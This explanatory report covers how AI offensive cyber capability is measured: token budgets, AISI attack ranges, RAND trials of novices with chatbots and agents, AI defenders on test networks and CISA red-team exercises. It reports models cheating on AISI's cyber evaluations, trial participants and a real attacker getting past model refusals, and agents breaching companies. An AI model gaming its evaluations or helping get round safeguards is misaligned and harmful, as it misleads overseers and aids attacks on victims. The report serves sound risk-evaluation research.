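A model uses tokens to read the output of its commands, plan, check its work and try again after mistakes, and longer attacks need more of each. AISI found that the tokens needed for a task rise roughly in proportion to the time a skilled person would take. A one-minute task takes thousands of tokens, an hour-long task millions and a week's work billions. A 20-hour range that takes tens of millions of tokens fits this pattern.

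Older models gained little from larger budgets because they lost track of what they had done and could not recover from failures. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, based on work with the security company Irregular, found that models released from November 2025 onward could make productive use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than testers normally allowed. To help them, AISI added software that condensed the record of earlier work, so that more of it fitted into the text a model can consider at once.

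Models solved about 8% of AISI's narrow tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. On those tasks, each doubling of the budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate. If The Last Ones followed the same pattern and each doubling added five points, a model that succeeded 30% of the time with 100 million tokens would succeed 45% of the time with 800 million.

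Nobody has shown that the ranges follow this rule exactly. But Mythos Preview was still making progress in April as it approached the 100-million limit, and AISI expected it to do better with a larger budget. Its score is therefore a lower bound, and its failure on Cooling Tower in April meant only that it did not finish within the budget. At the price of Opus 4.6, a run with ten times the budget would cost about $850, a small sum for a criminal who expects to sell a company's data or hold it to ransom.

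How testers divide the token budget matters as well as its size. With 100 million tokens, a tester can do one long run or ten runs of 10 million each. On easy tasks, several short attempts may work better, because a fresh start frees the model from an early mistake. On The Last Ones, all ten short runs would probably fail, since no tested model completed it with so few tokens. Testers need to report the budget per run and the number of runs, because the total alone doesn't determine either.

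Irregular has proposed measuring cost per success, which is the cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. For a model with Opus 4.6's price and a success rate of three in ten, that would be about $283, or $14 for each of the 20 hours an expert would need. AISI found that the cost per success on difficult tasks falls as the budget grows, then rises once the extra tokens mostly prolong runs that have already gone wrong. Cost per success is closer to uplift than a success rate is, but to measure uplift, researchers would still need to know the same attacker's cost without AI.

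Token budgets affect estimates of how fast AI is improving. In February 2026, AISI estimated that, with 2.5 million tokens per task, the length of narrow cyber tasks that models could complete 80% of the time had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. For models released over roughly the following half-year and the months before it, AISI found a trend about 60% steeper with 50 million tokens, because newer models gain more from a larger budget. AISI doesn't use its ranges for these estimates because it has only two.

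### A new checkpoint under an old name

Claude Mythos Preview had not completed Cooling Tower in April but had done so by May, although Anthropic had not released a model with a new name. AISI concluded that later versions of the same model can considerably change estimates of what the best AI can do.

Developers often continue to train a model after announcing it. Anthropic also gave the newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview to partner organisations, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*. Two published scores for "Mythos Preview" could therefore come from different systems that both had real users.

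The tested version of a model can also differ from the one most people can use. For the comparison with Kimi K3, CAISI and AISI turned off the American closed models' system-level safeguards so that refusals would not hide their abilities. This is the right way to measure what a model can do, but a novice with an ordinary account would face those safeguards, so the scores overstate the immediate help available to that person.

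### Open-weight models

Safeguards offer much less protection once a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Anyone can then copy the model, remove its tendency to refuse and run it where the developer can't monitor or ban them. Defenders therefore have roughly as long to prepare as open-weight models take to catch up with closed ones.

To measure the lag, AISI found the earlier closed model with the most similar scores and counted the months between the two releases. GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, two leading open-weight models of 2026, came out four to seven months after their closed equivalents. In AISI's tests of models released from January to September 2025, the lag had been six to ten months.

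Open models' lag behind closed models was at the longer end on the ranges. GLM-5.2 reached step 11 of The Last Ones on average. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been among the best closed models for hacking. A full-length run of DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $1.19 at advertised prices, compared with $46 for GLM-5.2. An attacker could run it about 70 times for the price of one run of Opus 4.6, but the extra runs would not help if the model always stalled before the end.

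Kimi K3 came out in July 2026, shortly after that comparison, and how far it lagged behind US models depends on the criterion. It was the first open-weight model to finish a simulated network attack, completing The Last Ones about three months after Mythos Preview became the first model to do so. Its average of 17 steps was close to the 16 of Opus 4.6, which was about five months older, but still well below the 28.5 averaged by the strongest US models.

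Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* attributes most of the remaining gap to difficulty keeping a long operation coherent and adapting to setbacks, and less of it to a lack of security knowledge. Every publicly evaluated model scored 0% on CyScenarioBench, Irregular's own test of long attacks, at the end of 2025. Closed models began to solve parts of it in early 2026, and Kimi K3 now has too.

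Another result from the joint assessment complicates this explanation by showing that Kimi K3 also lacked some technical skill. ExploitBench asks models to build attacks on V8, the software that runs web-page code in Google's Chrome browser. Kimi K3 did not gain the ability to run its own code on any of the 41 tasks, while the best models did so on an average of 20. Kimi K3 could still complete The Last Ones, which suggests that the range doesn't require exploits against software as well protected as a modern browser.

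CAISI and AISI also found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks. Moonshot has since released the weights. With 2.8 trillion parameters, the model needs expensive hardware, but people who can't afford that can pay for access through Moonshot's service.

### What the scores imply about real companies

AISI wrote in April that Mythos Preview could at least attack "small, weakly defended and vulnerable" company systems by itself, if it was directed to do so and given network access. AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended system. It expected undefended ranges to soon become too easy to separate the best models, and it planned new ones with active monitoring and real-time responses to intrusions.

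Anthropic made a much larger claim when it announced Mythos Preview, which it considered dangerous enough to justify an initiative of more than $100 million to secure critical software. According to Axios, Anthropic gave only about 40 organisations access and estimated that another company would need six to 18 months to release a model with similar abilities.

Some observers thought that this was exaggerated. Tom Quinn, writing for the technology site Digit, read AISI's April results as showing a model that was powerful on isolated tasks but struggled with complex attack chains, and concluded that Anthropic's warning was still unsettled. His reading was reasonable for the seven failed runs out of ten, but it gave too little weight to the three completed runs, since no earlier model had completed any. The newer checkpoint's six completions in May weakened his reading further.

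*Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?*, from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, discusses another objection, which is that no catastrophe followed the launch of GPT-5.5 even though it matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks. Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in June and concluded that Mythos Preview was a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the earlier trend. The practical gain in finding flaws was less clear.

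The rapid arrival of GPT-5.5 is good evidence that Anthropic overestimated its lead. But a second model with similar scores also makes it less likely that the first result was a fluke, so its arrival is weak evidence that the abilities were exaggerated. The absence of a catastrophe is weak evidence of exaggeration too. Axios reported that OpenAI kept strict guardrails on the public versions of its models and loosened them only for vetted defenders, so most criminals could not use either model as AISI had tested it.

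The sceptics have a stronger case against treating range scores as forecasts of damage. AISI's posts give no success rate for people on either range, with or without a model. Its estimate of 20 hours implies that a human expert could complete The Last Ones unaided, so a model might mainly save that expert time. A novice could gain much more, but would first have to get into the internal network, and AISI gave the model that access.

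## RAND's trial of people attacking with AI help

To measure uplift directly, researchers have to compare people attacking with AI to people attacking without it. AISI commissioned a randomised trial of this kind from RAND, a nonprofit American research institute. Between September 2025 and January 2026, 157 people attempted simulated attacks, half of them with AI chatbots. The chatbots made no statistically significant difference to how many people completed an attack.

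RAND published that result in May 2026. Four weeks later it reported that an AI agent, meaning a model that can run commands and act on the results, had solved the same challenges in under an hour each with very little human help. The two results are compatible, but the second suggests a novice who hands the work to an agent could now gain far more than the trial's participants did.

### The participants, the chatbots and the attack chains

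*Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) examines how much AI helps non-expert attackers. The trial compared novices with more technical participants, a few of whom had some background in cybersecurity. It did not cover state-backed hackers or professional penetration testers.

The researchers randomly chose half of the participants to have access to AI and put the other half in control groups without it. The two halves should therefore have been about equally skilled, so AI is the most likely explanation for any large difference in their results.

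The models included OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 3.7, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants had eight hours and used the models as chatbots. A chatbot can explain an error message or write a script, but the person has to know what to ask, try the answer on the target and report the result back.

The trial used three attack chains, with tasks in network operations, operating system exploitation, and finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities. Each chain had a series of questions, so the researchers could see how far people got as well as whether they finished. They also compared how long the finishers took.

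### What the chatbots changed

| Measure | Novices | Technical participants |
|---|---|---|
| Uplift in completing the easiest chain | 18 percentage points | 5 percentage points |
| Completion of the harder chains | Almost nobody, with or without AI | Almost nobody, with or without AI |
| Speed with AI, among people who finished a challenge | 2.2 times as fast | 1.4 times as fast |

Aguirre and colleagues describe the differences in speed as insignificant and the completion estimates as generally insignificant. An estimate is insignificant if chance could easily have produced it if AI made no difference. In a small trial, even a large, real effect can be insignificant.

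For a rough idea of the uncertainty, suppose that novices made up half the sample, with 40 in each group, and that 20% of them completed the easiest chain without AI and 38% with it. The 95% interval for the difference between two success rates, p₁ and p₀, in groups of n people each is approximately:

(p₁ − p₀) ± 1.96 √( p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₀(1 − p₀)/n )

With these invented baselines, the interval runs from just below zero to about 37 points, so the trial could have missed a large benefit to novices. RAND would have needed about 190 novices, more people than took part in the whole trial, to have an 80% chance of detecting an 18-point uplift.

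The difference between how much novices and technical participants gained is even less certain. If the technical group was the same size and its success rate rose from 60% to 65%, the 13-point difference would have a margin of error of about 29 points. RAND therefore calls the result only limited evidence that novices gain more.

Results from a hacking contest suggest the opposite. Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* reports that teams using AI agents completed challenges at a significantly higher rate than human-only teams in NeuroGrid, a 72-hour contest with 36 challenges. According to SecurityBrief's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026), experienced teams gained the most and less skilled teams had weaker results. But teams chose whether to use an agent, and those able to set one up may already have been more skilled.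 RAND's trial avoids that problem, although it is much smaller.

The trial provides much firmer evidence about the harder chains. If all 78 or so people with AI tried one of them and two finished, the true success rate with AI would be unlikely to exceed 9%. The chatbots of 2025 did not turn most of these people into capable attackers.

Novices gained most on the first questions in each chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift, meaning that AI gave people some combination of basic skills and motivation to continue, but didn't improve their performance equally at every stage. Such help may barely change the completion rate. If a chatbot raises a novice's chance of passing the first of three stages from 40% to 80%, but leaves it at 30% for each of the other two, the chance of finishing all three rises only from 3.6% to 7.2%. A trial with 157 people would probably not detect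 that increase.

The speed figures may also be skewed because they cover only people who finished, and AI may have changed who finished. If it enabled some slower novices to finish who would otherwise have given up, their long times would raise the AI group's average, and the benefit to any particular novice could be larger than the figure of 2.2 suggests.

Half of the people with AI encountered refusals, and 40% of those people needed three or more follow-up messages to get past them. The estimates therefore include the effect of the safeguards, which is appropriate if the goal is to measure what an ordinary customer can get from a model.

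### The same challenges, with an agent

Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, returned to the challenges with Claude Code, Anthropic's software for letting a model work directly on a computer, using Sonnet and Opus 4.6. It solved every challenge, each in under an hour, and the model fees were less than $20 in total. The researchers put no meaningful hacking knowledge in their prompts and stepped in only to get around frozen processes.

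This is good evidence that the agent can solve the challenges, but weaker evidence of how often it would. An agent that succeeds half the time would solve three challenges, each on the first attempt, one time in eight. Such uncertainty is common in this field. *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* (2026), a study of 400 runs against the same target, reports that the earlier studies it reviewed had not repeated trials of a model under identical conditions.

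The researchers also saw one model save time and money by using progress that another model had already made on a target. That run was not an end-to-end success, because the model had not carried out the whole attack itself. Testers can prevent this by restoring every machine to its original state between runs. Owners of real networks can't do this as easily, and RAND warns that agents could exploit whatever an earlier intruder left behind.

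Testers also need to read the logs to see how a model got its answer, since a shortcut that exists only because of a mistake in the test wouldn't help anyone attack a company. In July 2026 AISI reported that models had cheated in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

### How much of an intrusion the challenges cover

RAND calls the challenges "end-to-end attack chains" in the first study and "CTF challenges" in the second. A challenge can be both, since "CTF" describes how testers score an attack and "chain" describes how its stages fit together. But readers might imagine the takeover of a company network from the first study and three puzzles from the second.

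Results from The Last Ones suggest that RAND's chains are much shorter than a full intrusion. Opus 4.6 never finished that range, and no model finished it on fewer than 30 million tokens. That many tokens would cost about $25 at AISI's price for Opus 4.6, and RAND spent less than that on all of its challenges combined.

The questions may also have made the chains easier by showing people what to look for next. Sperisen and colleagues describe the targets as passive, vulnerable systems, so they want future tests to include active defenders.

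RAND's chains are therefore multi-stage tests, somewhere between a typical CTF task and a company-sized range. An agent that completes them can link several steps of an attack but may still fail at a 20-hour intrusion, as Opus 4.6 did.

### Why the two results are compatible

In the trial, the chatbot could help only through a person, who often didn't understand its advice. A novice might ask the wrong question, leave out the crucial line of an error message or give up after five hours. Claude Code, by contrast, reads the full error message itself and tries again when an attempt fails.

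The studies also measured different quantities. The trial estimated differences between people with and without AI, whereas the retest measured only the agent's own performance, with no control group. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* avoids "uplift" as a main term partly because researchers use it for different questions. Calling both of RAND's results "uplift" would wrongly suggest that they contradict each other.

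The models had improved too. Opus 4.6 is about six months newer than the newest models in the trial. If the length of cyber tasks that models can complete doubles every 4.7 months, as AISI estimated in February 2026, that length would have grown by a factor of about 2.4 over those six months. This is a rough guide, since AISI calls such measures inexact predictors of performance.

RAND changed both the model and the way of using it at once, so it is impossible to tell how much each contributed. Testing Opus 4.1 in Claude Code, or giving novices Opus 4.6 as a chatbot, would help separate the two effects. The distinction matters for deciding what to restrict, because if the improvement came mainly from the agent software, limits on chatbots would do little and older models might be more dangerous than the trial implies.

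Biologists have faced a similar question about a 2025 trial in which language models gave novices little help in the laboratory. Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reviewed the participants' transcripts and found that the models of mid-2025 had often given incorrect advice. Models from 2026 did better. An agent can take over much more of a hacker's work than a biologist's, because hacking takes place entirely on a computer, while a novice in the laboratory still has to do the physical work by hand, however good the advice becomes.

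### A novice who only has to start the agent

Let s be the agent's success rate when it works alone, and b the novice's success rate without AI. Let q be the chance that the novice gets the agent running on the task and then leaves it to work. If the novice fails to do that and falls back on their own skills, then:

success rate with AI = q·s + (1 − q)·b

Subtracting b, the success rate without AI, gives:

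uplift = q(s − b)

The table uses an invented agent that succeeds 60% of the time and a novice who succeeds 1% of the time without it.

| Chance the novice starts the agent properly (q) | Success rate with AI | Uplift (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6.9% | 5.9 |
| 50% | 30.5% | 29.5 |
| 90% | 54.1% | 53.1 |
| 100% | 60% | 59 |

As q approaches 100%, the uplift approaches s − b. For a novice who would almost never succeed unaided, this nearly equals the agent's own success rate.

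This makes the change between RAND's two studies easier to see. On the harder chains, b was close to zero, and success rates stayed there when people used chatbots. If an agent now completes those chains 90% of the time and 80% of novices can start the agent properly, the uplift is about 72 percentage points. The easiest chain leaves less room for improvement because more people could already finish it. With the invented baselines used earlier, a perfect agent could add at most 80 points for novices and 40 for technical participants.

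The formula assumes that a novice who starts the agent does not then worsen its performance. Evidence from biology suggests this is optimistic. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that novices with language models did worse than the models alone on many benchmarks, possibly because they relied on the models too little. Those novices were answering questions, so they could easily overrule a model's correct answer. An agent that works for an hour without input gives a novice fewer chances to interfere, but the novice could still stop it early or direct it at the wrong machine.

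A skilled person may instead raise the success rate above s, so the agent's score alone could understate what an expert and an agent can do together. In a comparison reported by SC Media, an agent took about 500 actions over an hour without finding the weakness in its target. A human analyst found an exposed management page with a default password and had full access within about five minutes. The researchers concluded that, at present, the best results come from having a human direct the work and an AI carry it out.

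### Access, targets and the use of stolen data

The calculation treats q as a single number, but q depends on whether a novice can get an account or a downloadable model, pay for the tokens, get the software working and get past refusals. Sperisen and colleagues acknowledge that some people may still find Claude Code daunting to install, but they expect this barrier to fall quickly, partly because chatbots can explain the installation. Safeguards matter more for range scores, because testers often switch them off, as CAISI and AISI did for the American models they compared with Kimi K3.

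Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies* (2026) describes a real attacker who easily bypassed most of the guardrails. Researchers at OALABS, a security research group, recovered more than 1,000 agent sessions from a server the attacker had used. The attacker often gave only vague prompts and left Claude to find the weaknesses and write the code. So q can be high for a determined novice, but one case can't establish that it usually is, because novices who give up at the first refusal rarely leave logs for researchers to find.

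RAND's test also gave the agent a machine that was certain to be vulnerable, whereas a criminal has to find one. This may be easy for someone who doesn't care who the victim is. GAO's *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026), from the US Congress's audit office, describes a low-skilled attacker who used commercial AI services and stolen login details to get into devices with weak passwords and no second login check. A novice who wants to break into one particular bank can't choose an easier target instead.

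Finally, the attacker has to profit from what the agent steals and avoid arrest. On a range, a model gets full marks for copying the database, but a real thief would still have to find a buyer or negotiate a ransom. Fadilpašić (2026), in *A newbie hacker used "vague, low-skill prompts" in Claude and Codex*, reports that the attacker in the OALABS case left "a few gaping holes in his work", which the agents evidently hadn't closed.

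These extra requirements can greatly reduce the uplift. For the invented agent and novice in the table, the uplift on the range is 47 points when q is 80%. If the novice also has a 30% chance of finding a suitable target and a 20% chance of making money from a successful theft, with or without AI, the chance of a profitable crime is 2.9% with AI and 0.06% without it. The uplift is then less than three points.

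The ratio of the two success rates is still about 48, because the added steps are equally hard in both cases. A novice who tried a hundred companies could expect about three profitable attacks instead of almost none. If AI also helps with choosing targets or writing ransom demands, both the difference and the ratio grow.

### Whether range results can replace human trials

Human trials are much slower than range tests, which take days. Almost nine months passed between the start of RAND's trial and its publication, and by then Opus 4.6 had made the main result a poor guide to current risk. If an agent can complete a range alone and a novice only needs to start the agent, a developer could reasonably question the need to recruit 157 people for a trial.

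This argument is mostly right for novices and tasks that agents already do reliably. Another trial of chatbots on RAND's three chains would waste money. But the retest is alarming largely because the first study showed that people nearly always failed the harder chains. Without that baseline, a sceptic could have argued that anyone with a free day and a search engine could do the same. AISI's ranges still have no such baseline, only an estimate of how long an expert would need.

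The argument is much weaker when the agent fails. A model that never completes a range, and so has an autonomous score of zero, may still save an expert days of work or take a novice through the stages they find hardest. Human expertise also remains valuable when agents work well. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions and found that people usually decided what to do while Claude decided how to do it. The more expertise people had, the more work Claude did per instruction. These were mostly ordinary users rather than attackers, but there is no obvious reason why expertise wouldn't help attackers too.

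Aguirre and colleagues recommend making studies of people working with AI a standard part of cyber assessments. These studies will need faster designs to keep up with new models. *RCTs for Human-AI Evaluation* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 16 people who run such trials. It describes emerging solutions, including shared task libraries and testing systems that track versions, so that a team could repeat a trial without rebuilding everything.

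Researchers also have to keep the control group away from AI, which is becoming harder. CyLab Academy's *Skill or Shortcut* reports that some participants in its 2026 hacking competition deployed agents, and some of their actions led to disqualification. A trial can avoid this problem by giving everyone AI and varying the model. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which people spent eight hours making a piece of AI training software run faster, using either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. The Fable 5 group took about 4.4 hours to match the Opus group's eight-hour result. This design measures how much more a new model helps than an old one, so researchers still need a baseline without AI, but they could collect it once and reuse it while the tasks stay the same.

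The most useful trial of novices would now measure q. Researchers could give each person an ordinary account with its safeguards on, a day to work and a range that the agent is known to complete. If the agent succeeds 60% of the time alone, and 30 of 100 novices succeeded with it but almost none could without it, q would be about one half.

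## Test networks with defenders in them

AISI's two ranges and RAND's challenges had no defenders, so the models didn't have to avoid detection. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, from April 2026, compares an AI attacker's results on the same networks with and without AI defenders. The attacker captured nothing in an hour on two MHBench networks when defenders covered every machine. With a defender on only one machine, it did nearly as well as it had with no defenders.

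Adding defenders can reduce a range score from 100% to zero. The study provides much less evidence about human security teams, because its defenders had unusual advantages and were not penalized for cutting off the servers they were protecting.

### Four meanings of "defended"

A tester who calls a network "defended" may mean any of four things.

| Meaning | Example | What the attacker must do |
|---|---|---|
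| Hardened settings | Strong passwords, and unneeded services switched off | Find a less obvious weakness, with no limit on attempts |
| Automatic blocking | A login page that locks out anyone who guesses wrongly too often | Work within fixed limits, usually by going more slowly |
| Alerts that someone reads | An analyst sees a warning about an odd login | Look like an ordinary user |
| A team that responds | Staff disconnect the machine and change its passwords | Reach the objective before they act, or find another way in |

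If hardened settings remove the flaw in the web server, the thief who wants the retailer's customer records can keep looking for another. Automatic blocking slows the thief down without identifying the thief's goal. An alert has no effect until someone reads it and recognises that it is real. A response team can remove access the thief already has, perhaps because of a mistake the thief made hours earlier.

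An active defender is a team of people or AI systems that responds to the intrusion. AISI's Zero Energy range has automatic controls but nobody monitoring it, so it has no active defender.

### The attacker and its opponents

Alias Robotics, a Spanish company, ran the study with CYBER RANGES, which sells security exercises to military, government and corporate clients. Three of the paper's authors work for CYBER RANGES, which would benefit if ranges with AI defenders became standard.

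The attacker was an agent running Claude Opus 4.6. It worked from a machine with standard hacking tools and received some starting addresses, but no network map or passwords for the targets. Its instructions were to behave like a patient, state-backed group. A person started each session with one message and sometimes told the agent to continue after a pause, but gave no tactical advice.

The defender was either another copy of Opus 4.6 or alias2-mini, a smaller model that organisations can run on their own hardware. It could block traffic, stop suspicious programs, change passwords, disconnect machines and set up decoys. On the two professional ranges from CYBER RANGES, the defender also had a full description of the network, administrator passwords, access to the monitoring systems and a 30-minute head start.

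### One hour on MHBench

The researchers tried three arrangements of defenders on two MHBench networks, with 60 minutes per session. The table shows how many flags the attacker captured.

| Defenders | Small Equifax network (6 flags) | Enterprise A (30 flags) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 20 |
| One agent on one machine | 4 | 18 to 21 |
| A separate agent for every machine | 0 | 0 |
| One agent in control of all machines | 0 | 0 |

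The paper gives only one result for each combination of network, arrangement and defending model. The results are still fairly convincing where defenders covered the whole network, because the attacker captured no flags in any of those eight sessions. If it had a 31% chance of capturing at least one flag in each session, it would fail in all eight only about one time in twenty.

Protecting one machine achieved little because the attacker could use another machine with the same weakness. Enterprise A has ten web servers that share a flaw, so a defender on one of them left the other nine open to attack.

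According to the paper's summary, defenders cut the attacker's success to between 0% and 55%. Those figures leave out the sessions with a single protected machine, in which the attacker took 60% to 70% of the flags, and a session on a professional range where alias2-mini did not change the number of machines lost.

The paper's measure of defensive success is generous too. Even without a defender, the attacker never reached the ten database flags on Enterprise A, but the researchers still counted those flags as protected by the defender. One defender therefore scored 30% in a session where the attacker took 21 flags, one more than it had taken without a defender.

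### Longer attacks on professional ranges

The professional ranges have fewer machines than Enterprise A, but they are more complex and realistic. One models a technology company's network. The other models a healthcare provider and a government agency, each with its own accounts, email and firewalls. On these ranges, the researchers counted the machines the attacker gained full control of.

| Range | Defender | Duration | Machines taken |
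|---|---|---|---|
| Company | None | 5 h 4 min | 6 of 13 |
| Company | None | 4 h 11 min | 11 of 13 |
| Company | Opus 4.6 | 12 h 9 min | 6 of 13 |
| Company | alias2-mini | 4 h 45 min | 11 of 13 |
| Two organisations | None, first session | 4 h 10 min | 3 of 15 |
| Two organisations | None, all sessions | About 48 h | 16, some outside the original 15 |
| Two organisations | Opus 4.6 | 6 h 53 min | 0 of 15 |
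| Two organisations | alias2-mini | 4 h 39 min | 0 of 15 |

On the company range, the paper credits the Opus defender with a 45% cut in machines lost, from 11 to 6. But one of the two undefended sessions also ended with six machines lost, partly because some workstations crashed. The increase in time is better evidence that the defender helped. The defender changed every password in the company's central account system, which forced the attacker to find the new ones. The monitoring software had recorded those changes and still had its factory password, so the attacker was able to read the new passwords there and take over the account system.

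The smaller defender detected the attacker on this range in about 20 minutes, compared with about two hours for Opus 4.6. However, early detection helped very little because the smaller defender changed no passwords and locked itself out of its own machine in the fourth hour.

On the two-organisation range, the Opus defender detected the attack after 32 minutes and contained it 16 minutes later. The attacker spent the next six hours failing to get back in. The alias2-mini defender got the same score while doing almost nothing useful, so the Opus result may not be a clear win for active defence. alias2-mini put its blocking rules on its own machine, watched the wrong part of the network and never detected the attack. Strong passwords and limits on repeated logins, already in place before the defender arrived, kept the attacker out.

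The defended sessions were also shorter, which favours the defenders. The attacker needed about 48 hours to take over this range when it was undefended, and controlled only three machines after the first four hours. The researchers stopped the defended sessions after five to seven hours because the attacker was no longer making progress. A fair comparison would give the attacker the same time in both conditions and repeat each condition several times.

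A defender's speed matters as well as its skill. A 48-minute response worked on this range but would have been too late on the small Equifax network, where the attacker captured every flag in under half an hour when there was no defender.

### Can AI defenders stand in for a human team?

The researchers told the MHBench defenders to keep services running, but on Enterprise A, the defenders that covered the whole network blocked so much traffic that every server became unreachable. This would protect a retailer's customer records but also stop it from doing business. A human team would rarely have permission to do this, and managers would soon notice.

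Automated defence looks worse in experiments that penalise disruption. *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents* (Nyberg, Sommestad and colleagues, 2026) used a range with 37 virtual machines and simulated staff doing routine work. An automated attacker had two hours, and defenders could shut machines down or isolate them. Each defender's score combined the harm from the attack with a penalty for lost services.

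Five people with experience reading security logs performed best overall. A simple set of rules blocked the attack well but caused a lot of disruption because it reacted to every alert. Agents trained through trial and error in a simulator came closest to the human results but handled false alarms worse than people did. These agents weren't language models, so the experiment doesn't show how Opus 4.6 would compare with the five people.

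*Large Language Models are Autonomous Cyber Defenders* (Castro, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) tested language models in a simpler simulation that deducts points when legitimate users lose service. A team of defenders using GPT-4o-mini averaged about −2,547 points, compared with −493 for defenders trained on the simulation. Against one type of attacker, the GPT-4o-mini team scored worse than having no defenders, although the researchers thought the scoring was partly to blame. Because they ran only two episodes per set-up and the model is now very old, the study is mainly useful as a reminder that a defender can do more damage than it prevents.

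*COHORT* (Frydman, Zilberman and colleagues, 2026) tested hardening alone. A group of AI agents wrote changes to a network's settings, and the researchers then replayed a scripted attack to see whether the changes helped. About 47% of the changes both disrupted the attack and left the network connected, compared with 11% for a single agent using the same model. Even the 47% figure may be too high, because the researchers checked only basic local and internet connections, and both checks could pass while a company's online shop was down.

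AI defenders are therefore a reasonable substitute for a fast administrator who knows an attack is coming, but so far a poor one for a security team that has to decide which of many alerts justify interrupting the business. Settling the question would require testing a leading language model and a human team on the same range against the same attacker, which none of these studies did.

### Why an undefended score can't measure stealth

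Suppose a noisy attacker takes 100 actions, each with a 5% chance of causing an alert that leads defenders to remove it. The attacker completes all 100 without being removed 0.6% of the time (0.95¹⁰⁰). A quieter attacker that takes 20 actions with a 0.5% risk each succeeds 90% of the time. On a range with no defenders and no penalty for alerts, both can get full marks.

The quiet attacker may even do worse there, because waiting uses up time. The attacker in *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* had instructions to lie low for two to three days if it strongly suspected detection. MHBench sessions lasted an hour, so an attacker that followed those instructions would still have been waiting when the session ended.

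The agent was noisy. It scanned widely and guessed thousands of passwords, and the two-organisation range recorded 4,157 alerts in the first 32 minutes. The researchers concede that this probably made their defenders look better at detection than they are. An equally capable but quieter attacker might have lasted much longer, so the scores from defended networks don't set an upper limit on what a model could do.

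Some tests now measure stealth separately. *StealthBench* (2026) uses AI judges to check records of attacks for giveaways, such as leaked passwords and actions that would set off alerts. No model's "safe success rate" exceeded 54%. The benchmark has not yet shown that real detection software would catch the same mistakes. Irregular also gives models evasion scores.

Testers could improve undefended ranges with little effort by installing ordinary monitoring software, recording every alert and reporting how far the model got before the first serious one. They would have to tell the model that alerts count against it, since the task would otherwise include no incentive to avoid them. This still wouldn't test how the model responds when a defender cuts off its access.

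### CISA's attacks on two real organisations

In August 2026 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA, which is separate from CAISI, the body that tests AI models) described two exercises in which its human red teams attacked real organisations. The two exercises ran at the same time and used similar methods. Both organisations had volunteered, and CISA did not name them.

At a government organisation, the team sent deceptive emails from an internal address and gained access to four workstations. It then took control of the domain, the central system that manages accounts and permissions, and reached three sensitive business systems, according to The Hacker News' *CISA Red Team Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs, One Detected Nothing* (2026).

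The defenders' monitoring tools worked. Starks (2026) explains in *Water sector passes, government sector fails attempts to spot and halt simulated CISA attack* that CISA's team could read the security staff's email and watched low- and medium-severity alerts arrive without a response. The alerts were buried among thousands of false alarms. The Hacker News adds that analysts had limited authority to act, and that they dismissed one genuine alert because they couldn't work out who owned the machine.

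At a water organisation, three employees clicked on a malicious link. The security team isolated their workstations after 2, 10 and 20 minutes, which ended the intrusion. CISA wanted to test the rest of the network, so it asked insiders to run its software on an ordinary machine and continued from there as an assumed breach. CISA's team then took over this organisation's domain as well. Defenders did not catch it again until it reached a machine at the edge of the industrial network, and it never entered the industrial systems.

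*CISA Red Team Fully Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs* (Paganini, 2026) and Starks, whose headline says the water sector passed, describe the same exercise. The two headlines can both fit the results because the outcome depends on where the attack is taken to start. The red team succeeded at both organisations if it is assumed to have already breached the network. Starting from outside, it succeeded end to end only at the government organisation, because insiders had to restore its access at the other.

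*Dynamic Cyber Ranges* left out several difficulties that defenders faced in the exercises. Its AI defenders knew an attack was coming and had full control of the machines they covered. They didn't have to find the owner of a server or ask permission to disconnect it. The attacker also had instructions to leave the defender's own machine alone, whereas CISA's team went straight to the defenders' email. *CISA identifies security hurdles that led to very different results* (Geller, 2026) lists divided operations, too many technologies and poor visibility of cloud systems as the main lessons, and a range with one defender in full control has none of these problems.

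### Are undefended ranges too easy?

People who discount results from undefended networks can cite the water organisation, whose staff ended a skilled intrusion within minutes. A model as noisy as the one in *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* would probably have been even easier to notice. On this view, a model that completes The Last Ones has beaten an unmonitored network, and any competent company would have monitored it.

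However, many organisations don't monitor their networks, or monitor them badly. The government organisation did not notice that its domain had been compromised. CISA (2024) reported a similar failure at a civilian federal agency, where CISA's team went undetected throughout the first phase of an exercise. Small firms with no security staff are presumably even less likely to notice an intrusion.

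Both sides are right about some victims, and which ones matter depends on the attacker. Suppose 30% of companies respond as poorly as the government organisation, and a model succeeds in 60% of attacks on them but only 2% of attacks on the rest. Its overall success rate is:

0.3 × 60% + 0.7 × 2% = 19.4%

A criminal who attacks ten companies at random has an 88% chance of breaking into at least one, while a spy who needs to get into one particular well-run bank has a 2% chance. The 60% score from the undefended network would greatly overstate the spy's chance, but it would be a fair estimate for attacks on the weakest victims.

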